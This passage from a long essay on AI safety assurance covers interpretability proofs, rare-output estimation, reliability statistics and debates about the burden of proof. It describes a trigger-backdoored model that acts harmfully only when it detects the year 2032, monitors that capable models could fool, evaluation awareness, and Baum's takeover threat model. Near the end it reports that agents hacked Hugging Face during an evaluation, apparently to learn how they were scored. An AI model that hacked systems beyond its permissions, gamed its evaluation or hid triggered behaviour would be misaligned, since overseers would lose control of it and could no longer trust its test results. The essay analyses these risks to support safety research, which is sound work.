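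You can prove how accurately a network picks the largest number in a list by running it on every possible list, but there are already 100 million lists of four whole numbers below 100. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. As a simplified example, suppose the network gives nearly all its attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to. A program can check the claim about attention by comparing numbers two at a time, and the claim about copying by checking each number once. This takes about 10,000 checks instead of 100 million runs. The program must also show that the remaining attention to smaller numbers is too weak to change the answer. If it can't show this for an input, it counts that input as a possible failure.

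The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation only lowers the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how proofs can therefore test interpretability research, since more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs. A diagram of features offers no such check, and a mistaken one may look as convincing as a correct one.

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was what their explanations left out. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained effects, each changing a score by between −0.01 and 0.01. If the effects are independent, they will mostly cancel out and change the score by about 0.06. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every effect changes the score by 0.01 in the same direction, for a total of 1. In a deeper network, this exaggerated uncertainty would carry over from each layer to the next,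 until the bound was too loose to be useful.

The transformers in these proofs had a single attention layer, without the layers of neurons or the rescaling of activity that language models use. Even for these simple models, Gross and colleagues couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about how attention to a number affects the output. The bounds also concern average accuracy, so a proven accuracy of 95% would still allow the model to fail on one input in 20. For larger models, they suggest relaxing the worst-case guarantee to a heuristic one about typical cases.

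### Searching inputs or extrapolating from activity

Even without a worst-case guarantee, a researcher can try to use a model's internals to estimate the probability of a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this as a research problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish words, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. The rare event was that a token chosen in advance would be the model's most probable next token. They found the true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion texts. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

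Two of the methods search for inputs using the model's gradients, which measure how much each change to the text would raise the target token's score. They sample texts that make the target more likely, then correct for this bias as importance sampling over outputs does. One method adjusts each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changes one token at a time and scores the whole text, so it can use combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models.

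Another method, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, can estimate the target's probability without finding a text that produces it. It splits the model's activity just before the output into two parts, a and b, and treats them as independent. Suppose the model produces the target only if both parts are unusually favourable, and each is favourable once in 10,000 runs. In 65,000 runs, each part will be favourable about six or seven times, but most likely never both at once. The method pairs the a from every run with the b from every run, which makes 4.3 billion combinations. Both parts will be favourable in about 43 of these, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million.

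Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, but searching over inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that looking inside a model will help with prediction. Wu and Hilton nonetheless expect input search to fail in some important cases. One example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives the string's probability as about one in 10^77.

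Hilton has since explained how this might apply to a model that behaves harmfully only when it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who invents news articles from 2032 may get some detail wrong, and the model may detect the mistake. If the tester randomises the names and events instead, a few of the possible articles will be convincing, even if none of the sampled articles are. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different sign of the date, and the harmful behaviour occurs only when all three are active. An algorithm that found this structure could estimate how often they would be active together, without anyone writing an article that activates them all.

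### The cost of underestimating

Which method looks best depends on how one scores the errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, and the input searches often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that someone testing a real model would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

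They propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also add a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of simulated internal states and ranks them by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the lowest-ranked states, copies the others, varies the copies slightly and repeats. If each round keeps half the states, 30 rounds correspond to a probability of (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion.

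Parulekar and Liu tested this on the same models and the same range of probabilities, 10^-9 to 10^-5. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation did better. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, because it treats the two parts of the activity as independent when they aren't. A developer screening for catastrophes might prefer that bias, but one with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not. The input searches frequently found no text that produced the rarest outputs and gave an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton's ranking partly reflects how they adjusted those estimates.

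The evidence is weakest where the probabilities are lowest. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so even the "true" value has an error of about 48%. The simulated states may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certificates of safety and that nobody has tested whether their findings hold for modern models. An operator worried about a single token could simply block it, but harmful plans and instructions span many tokens and can't be defined so simply.

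### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since returned to simpler networks to test whether using a network's internals can beat sampling at all. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They give the networks random weights and estimate the average output over inputs that follow a bell curve.

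A formula can give the average output of a single ReLU, the unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006. ARC's algorithm extends this approach to whole networks. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, tracking the neurons' averages, how strongly pairs of neurons vary together, and some relations among three or more. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated signals, so its input stays close to a bell curve and the algorithm can ignore the most complicated relations.

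For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked relations among four neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that with four layers the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

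The advantage was larger for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples. A tester who ran that many samples would almost certainly have seen no such event. This is the first clear case in which reading a network's weights gives a better rate forecast than running it, but the networks tested had random weights and had not learned to do anything.

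### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, every type of network has an estimation algorithm, and every network of that type has a short explanation of its structure that lets the algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would in about the same time. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the size of the network. The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which means that it derives its estimate from the network's structure, without relying on the cases it has tried being typical.

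ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm without an explanation for those outputs would count the 100 inputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing in its analysis implies that they behave the same way.

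Such algorithms should keep up with sampling because any departure from the simple analysis that is too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. The remaining departures are random, and the algorithm can handle them as well as a sampler can by running some cases. In structured networks it might do far better than sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is then one in 10^18. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing all three together would take about 10^18.

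As first stated, the principle allowed an "explanation" that simply gave the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring one explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The explanation would be written for an algorithm and might be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. If this worked, a developer could forecast the rate of catastrophic outputs without anyone understanding why they occur.

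### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. The base case is to explain a network with random weights, since every network starts out with them. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. Nobody has found a way to do this for realistic networks, and ARC expects it to be much harder than the base case.

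Training is a problem because it makes some complicated relations important. Suppose Password's phrase has five common words. Knowing one or two of them barely helps predict whether Password will fail, because the failure rate depends only on the combination of all five. An algorithm that tracks relations among at most four things would miss this combination. Such a combination would hardly ever matter in a random network, but training can make one among trillions important.

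The explanation would have to identify these combinations, and finding them in a finished network may be infeasible, as with a cryptographic backdoor. ARC therefore hopes to build the explanation alongside the network, using the record of training to see where each structure came from. It would accept doubling the computation needed to produce a model to do this. By the time of *Competing with sampling*, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

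Even a complete solution would leave open the two unknowns in Dullien's sum, which are what users will type and which outputs count as catastrophic. Wu and colleagues specify their inputs with a formula and list inputs known only from examples as a further challenge, but nobody has a formula for what users will type. ARC suggests building a detector for catastrophic outputs from language models, but acknowledges that a more capable model could fool it.

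### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

Researchers disagree about how much this will achieve for the largest models. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. In 2025, he was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would be able to do this within five to ten years. But he worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and said Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

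Nanda is less hopeful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he doesn't expect current research, whether on internals or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of judging whether superintelligent systems are safe. The methods make errors, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is actually doing to check them against. Showing that a model contains no deception is also much harder than finding an instance of it. He still wants more interpretability research, as one layer of defence among several. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

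Amodei's figures illustrate how hard it is to show that a model lacks a dangerous feature. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. By those numbers, they had found at most about 3%. If a single feature caused a dangerous behaviour and were no easier to find than the rest, the search would miss it about 97% of the time. Better tools would find more features, but a developer would also need to know how many were left.

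Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different degrees of understanding. A scan that detects most problems would be very valuable, and Nanda's argument doesn't rule one out. But Amodei also suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, which would require predicting how a model responds to prompts nobody has written. None of the methods above has come close to doing that in a large model.

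Nanda's team has accordingly given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now chooses tasks on which it can measure success in today's models, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a pattern to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. This kind of work can show whether a test result depends on the model recognising the test, without anyone having to understand the rest of the network.

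### Is full reverse engineering possible?

Researchers were already divided over complete reverse engineering about two years before Nanda's team gave it up. In 2023, Lucius and Charbel debated it on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, with Mateusz moderating. Lucius, an interpretability researcher, agreed that most published work in the field was poor but thought complete reverse engineering was quite feasible. Charbel had just written *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which argues that most things people want from interpretability are probably easier to get without it.

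Lucius bases his case on the fact that networks work on data they were not trained on. A model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could fit every point in its training set and still be useless on anything else, because it would only be a lookup table. GPT-3 does well on new text, so he infers that it must be running an algorithm much simpler than its list of parameters. He thinks researchers fail to find this algorithm because they look at neurons, which is like trying to understand a laptop by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser. The right mathematical description, he argues, would separate the network into parts that researchers could study independently.

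Charbel pointed to a study of how GPT-2 chooses between "John" and "Mary" as the next word in a sentence. The study's description of the mechanism is already very large, yet it doesn't account for all of the model's performance on that one choice. He also doubted that everything a network learns has a short description. Strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and a network may do the same. Lucius replied that memorised facts are the easy part, because one can treat them as a database and study how the rest of the algorithm uses it. He conceded that he trusted only one reverse-engineering result, on a tiny transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

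Lucius gives a good reason to think that a shorter description exists, but it may still be very long. A description a hundredth the size of a 200-gigabyte model file would be as long as a text of more than 300 million words. Charbel thought it would be easier to write a comparable system from scratch than to recover one from a trained network. Developers could then also choose a structure they can reason about, as they can with multiplication, but nobody knew how to write such a system by hand.

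Lucius's standard for success is that researchers could write a language model as an ordinary program, without any training. Meeting it would be an extraordinary achievement, but it might not make the model's behaviour predictable. A fully understood model's behaviour would still depend on its context, just as a Python interpreter's behaviour depends on the program it runs. Developers would need a proof, or at least a good estimate, of what the model does across the contexts they had not tried.

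## What limited understanding implies for confidence in safety

Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, and the best estimates cover only some contexts and some kinds of failure. Some people conclude that nobody can be highly confident that a capable model is safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. To be highly confident that a system won't do something, people need knowledge of how it works, a record that covers the conditions of use, or limits on what it can cause.
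2. Nobody knows in enough detail how a capable language model works.
3. The record covers only some of the conditions of use.
4. The limits weaken as developers give models more access.

If all four are true, high confidence in safety is unjustified. This conclusion is about what people know, so it could be true even if every existing model were harmless.

The confidence we need in a system's safety depends on the stakes. Being 99% sure is enough for a spam filter, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe, where a 1% risk is enormous. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests commercial aviation as a crude yardstick. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He would treat that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the whole species.

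### A failure outside the record

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why the first premise lists three separate grounds. The shuttle exploded after launch because cold weather had affected its booster rocket seals, and all seven crew members died. According to Price, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

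The flight record couldn't show who was right about the risk. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th flight, and even with a risk of one in 100 per flight, the first 24 would all have succeeded 79% of the time. None of those 24 launches had taken place in such cold weather. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, warned against launching because they understood how the seals worked, but managers overruled them. The shuttle also had no crew escape system to limit the harm once the seals failed.

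Understanding a mechanism is valuable because it helps people predict what will happen in conditions nobody has tried. Developers have some understanding of this kind for language models, such as the feature that gave early warning of emergent misalignment, but nobody can yet predict a model's extreme actions the way Boisjoly predicted the failure of the seals. The second premise is therefore true of catastrophes, though models are not complete mysteries.

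### People, animals and medicines

One could object that people trust many things without knowing how they work. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding them. Blind people trust guide dogs, and employers hire staff, without knowing how their brains work. If this is reasonable, we shouldn't need to understand how a language model works to trust it either.

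The first premise allows for such cases, because a good record or firm limits can replace an explanation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe how people come to trust a new product by treating it as a member of a population of similar products whose behaviour they know. This can go wrong if the known examples aren't typical of the population, or if the new product doesn't belong to it.

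A new employee belongs to a population of billions, and people have a lifetime's experience of how its members behave. A new language model has far fewer predecessors, all of them recent, and its developer has usually changed how it was made. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the trust that a run of successes can justify. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next product succeeds is

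(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next model succeeds as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row. After ten successful models this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh fails. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successful models in a row. The formula also assumes that every model has the same chance of success, which is doubtful if each one is more capable than the last.

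A language model learned from human writing, and its post-training selected a decent character, so perhaps it belongs to the human population in a sense. This is a reason to expect decent behaviour in familiar situations. But models differ from people in ways that matter for prediction. For example, they are more sensitive than most people to the wording of a request. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software in general lacks the continuity that engineers rely on elsewhere. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, but software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would have picked out.

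Much of the rest of our trust in people and animals comes from limits on what they can do. A dog can bite someone but can't empty a bank account. An employee works at human speed and can be dismissed or prosecuted, and banks still require a second signature for large payments. If one employee in 10,000 would help a fraudster, a firm with 10,000 staff has about one such person. But a million copies of a model can run at once, and a flaw in the model is present in every copy.

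Medicines are the closest comparison, because regulators approve them mainly on the evidence of trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a certain side effect, the 3/n bound used earlier for harmful outputs puts its rate below about 0.1%. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could still suffer it. Trials can also leave out a condition that matters. Nobody had properly tested the sedative thalidomide in pregnancy before it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

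People accept some risk from a new medicine without extreme confidence in its safety, because any harm comes to patients one at a time and doctors can stop prescribing it. The same reasoning supports releasing a chatbot whose worst likely failure is a bad answer to one user, but not giving a model control of something that could harm millions of people before anyone notices.

### Billions of conversations without a catastrophe

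Chatbots have held billions of conversations without causing a catastrophe, which sounds like overwhelming evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a record of this kind can show. Suppose that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that the observer began with no idea of its failure rate. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The same ratio applies to longer periods, so an even chance of a billion hours without a failure requires having already observed a billion hours without one.

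Suppose that people have sent language models a billion queries a day for 1,000 days, a trillion in all, without a catastrophe. The 3/n bound is then three catastrophes per trillion queries. Another year at the same pace would bring 365 billion queries, so the bound allows about one catastrophe in that year. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 73% chance that the year passes without one.

Both results depend on the length of the record, which is less than three years, and not on the number of queries a day. Ten times as many queries a day would make the bound for each query ten times lower, but the coming year would also bring ten times as many queries. But if use grows tenfold from now on, 1,000 days' worth of queries at the current rate will arrive in 100 days.

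The remaining 27% depends on starting with no idea of the failure rate, which nobody really does, so it is not a forecast of catastrophe. Most people who feel sure that next year will be safe are relying on something else, usually the belief that a chatbot has no means of causing a catastrophe. That belief may well be right, but the conversations don't justify it.

The record also has to come from the conditions in which the model will be used. A trillion questions about recipes and homework provide little evidence about how an agent will behave when it administers a company's servers. For ordinary chatbots, the record is good evidence that catastrophes are at least very rare, so the third premise is much weaker for them than for agents with new powers.

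Part of the record also comes from earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time to regain their earlier confidence in it. A repair to ordinary software may alter a few lines, whereas retraining alters billions of numbers and can change a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the training data, as happens in emergent misalignment.

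### Testing for one failure in a billion

Aviation engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this rate would leave a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. To measure that rate, a tester has to see at least one failure, and preferably several. The table gives the expected time until the first failure.

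| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had fixed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had fixed six. If that trend continued, they would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took nearly 12 times as much testing.

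Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of ten billion hours. Flight computers don't qualify because they handle ten or more inputs a second.

Language models are easier to test in this respect, since a developer can run many copies in parallel. A million copies would cut the expected wait to a little over a year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. For a language model, the doubts are whether simulated users behave like real ones and whether the judges mark outputs correctly. If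 the simulation is unrealistic, even a billion runs give a precise estimate only of the failure rate in the simulation, not of the rate in real use.

The difficulty is well known in industry. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini stress in their later paper that they never claimed a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. The email sorter restricted to four labels may exceed any target, because its guarantee doesn't depend on testing.

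### Are models capable enough to cause a catastrophe?

Another objection is that models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tended to act badly. If so, neither an explanation nor a long record is necessary. The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He saw "no plausible mechanism" because a language model only talks, and only when a person prompts it. He argued that it couldn't use a banking system, for instance, unless somebody built and trained it to. He acknowledged that engineers might one day build more autonomous systems. Within three years, people were using agents daily to run commands.

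A more careful version is Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considers a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world and cause a catastrophe. From earlier theoretical work, he takes six capabilities that this might require:

- improving their own intelligence
- strategic planning
- manipulating people
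- hacking
- developing new technology
- producing economic value

The seventh characteristic is having dangerous goals. He writes the risk as

R = P_T × P_K

where P_T is the probability that a system is able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results.

Baum judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time. Their greatest weakness was planning. For example, when asked for a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, GPT-4 gave "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Models were useful to human hackers and scientists, but he thought they were far from hacking or inventing on their own initiative. They showed substantial promise only in manipulation and economic productivity.

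He didn't put the risk at zero, because models might have undiscovered abilities or be hiding them, and the list of requirements might be wrong. He also could not settle whether models had dangerous goals, partly because they are black boxes even to their designers. His reassuring conclusion therefore depended on the models' limited abilities. As models become more capable, P_T rises and the conclusion depends more on P_K, but estimating P_K requires knowledge of the models' mechanisms that researchers lack.

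Baum's description of current models is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. The attack is much closer to the independent hacking that Baum thought models could not do. Payne's war games also show models planning against an opponent over many turns, though in a simple setting. None of this establishes that a model could take over the world, but Baum's comparison needs repeating with newer models. He recommended watching for increases in these capabilities as warning signs.

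The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a different lesson from the 2026 Hugging Face attack in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He writes that millions of software developers use agents every day "with minimal issues". He thinks the attack happened because OpenAI gave agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many of these agents into a poorly secured environment. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

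One of his readers objected that within a year models had gone from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning problems, to solving it completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports a smaller but still large rise under its standard conditions, from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. This rise is a reason not to be sure what models will be unable to do in a year, though a puzzle score can't show that superintelligence is near.

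Even if Newport is right about superintelligence, that doesn't justify high confidence in safety. Shevlane and colleagues suggest counting hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as a catastrophe, and software of ordinary intelligence might cause that much if it were badly placed. Newport's own example also supports the argument he would presumably reject. The agents had a good record while their restrictions were in place, but that record did not carry over to a configuration with different limits, which produced an attack.

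The fourth premise needs a qualification, because limits on a model weaken only if someone loosens them. As long as an operator tightly restricts a model's tools, we can still be highly confident about what the model can't do, however capable it is. The conclusion therefore depends on the model's access as well as the model itself, and it is strongest for capable agents with broad permissions.

### When the safety argument is wrong

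Suppose a developer has a careful argument that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure assumes that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6 to the total risk, while the case where the argument is sound adds only about 10^-9. The total is about one in a million, 1,000 times the stated figure, and reducing the stated figure to one in a trillion would hardly change it.

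*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low, even if the collider is perfectly safe.

Most arguments have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions include only the serious errors that somebody noticed. They also cite studies of hospitals, where about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong even though lives depend on them.

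"Probing the Improbable" describes three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculations may contain a mistake. In a safety argument for a language model, the theory might be that extreme scores lie on a straight line, the model might be that the test prompts resemble real use, and the calculation might be a count of harmful replies by an unreliable judge. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the tests missed an important condition, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case. The total risk is then at least one in 2,000, however many tests the language model passed. Anyone who claims a much lower risk has to explain why one of those probabilities should be far smaller.

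Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only a tiny amount lower, so nearly any alternative estimate is higher.

A second objection is that no argument is certain, so the formula would make every safety claim hopeless. They answer that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For this reason, an operator might both test a model and restrict its tools.

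The flaws in different safety arguments are often related. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could make up for another's errors. This improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that were hard for one version were hard for the others too. Safety arguments for a language model can share a weakness in the same way. If a developer uses the same judge to mark the tests and to monitor the model in use, both will miss any harmful output that the judge can't recognise.

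### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes the reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of committing this fallacy about AI.

Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the essay that Alexander criticises, that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI. On predictions of human extinction he writes, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He thinks that people who keep arguing about the future grow more pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than success. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports alignment research and has funded some.

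Alexander looks for a sound argument behind this and tests three candidates using the example of a hypothetical 100-mile-long starship approaching Earth.

One argument for confidence in safety is that few things have ever threatened to wipe out humanity, so the base rate is low. But unprecedented events, such as the arrival of alien starships, have no base rate, and people can choose the comparison that suits them. None of the about one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity. Yet Alexander says that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor. The two comparisons give base rates of about 0% and 100%.

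The second is that extinction is only one of many possibilities. But counting possibilities doesn't measure the risk, because the count depends only on how finely someone divides them. If the visit could end in 100 ways and one of them kills everybody, counting would put the risk at 1%. Adding another 100 harmless endings to the list would halve that estimate, even though nobody had learned anything new about the visit.

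The third is that we should treat the danger as zero because nobody has proved it. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied whether it did.

None of the three includes Cowen's better argument, that stopping isn't possible. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He replies that the world is about to change whatever anyone does, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. The question is then whether we get something in return for the upheaval, and he expects the benefits to be immense. Uncertainty about the outcome doesn't refute this argument, because it is about what to do when every option is risky. But the argument gives no reason to think that any particular model is safe, and someone deciding whether to connect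 a model to a power grid can usually leave things as they are.

### Ignorance is not evidence of danger

Not understanding a model isn't evidence that it will probably cause a catastrophe, just as it isn't evidence that the model is safe. A tester who hasn't tried the phrase that makes Password fail can't distinguish Password from a model that never fails, but that is no reason to assume that the model being tested is Password.

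Alexander suggests that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. He doesn't apply this rule to AI, for which he estimates a 33% chance of extinction after much thought. Applying it to a list of feared events would be a mistake. If ten independent catastrophes each had a 50% chance, the chance of at least one would be 99.9%. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the fault Alexander finds in the argument from many outcomes.

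Ord and colleagues' formula also weakens the case for confident pessimism. If an argument makes catastrophe 99.9% certain but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the overall risk is about 71%. That is still terrible, but an argument with many doubtful steps would give a much lower figure. A person who rejects both extremes therefore has to estimate an intermediate risk from the available evidence, such as how models have behaved with tools and what their access would let them do. People who weigh this evidence differently will reach different estimates.

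### Where the burden of proof lies

When neither side can prove its case, much depends on which side has the burden of proof. The episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) states that people who fear AI will destroy humanity "need to make a more convincing case". It adds that he finds them too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

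Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that if wrongly dismissing a danger could kill billions of people, the case for dismissing it has to be extremely strong, but the case for taking it seriously does not.

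This reasoning could forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the problem does not apply to AI because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This is a fair answer if those experts have some basis for their numbers, but Baum, who takes the risk seriously, warns that there may be no real experts on many questions about future AI.

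Price's principle also helps identify which risks to take seriously, but taking a risk seriously doesn't require forbidding the technology. Cowen is right that restrictions have drawbacks, including the loss of whatever good a model would have done. Both concerns are easier to address when the decision is about one model and one set of permissions. Letting a model draft emails requires little evidence of safety because a mistake does little harm. A company that wants to let the same model operate a chemical plant should have to supply much more evidence, and it is in a better position than its critics to collect it.

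The company may be unable to demonstrate that the system meets the requirement, and engineers disagree about what should happen then. Littlewood and Strigini report that some people cited their work to defend the existing rules for aircraft software, arguing that regulators can't demand a demonstration that is infeasible. They reject this argument because the lack of a demonstration shows that the evidence supports only limited confidence. That leaves the operator three honest choices. It can use the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, decide not to use it, or set a less demanding requirement and treat the remaining risk as a matter for public decision.

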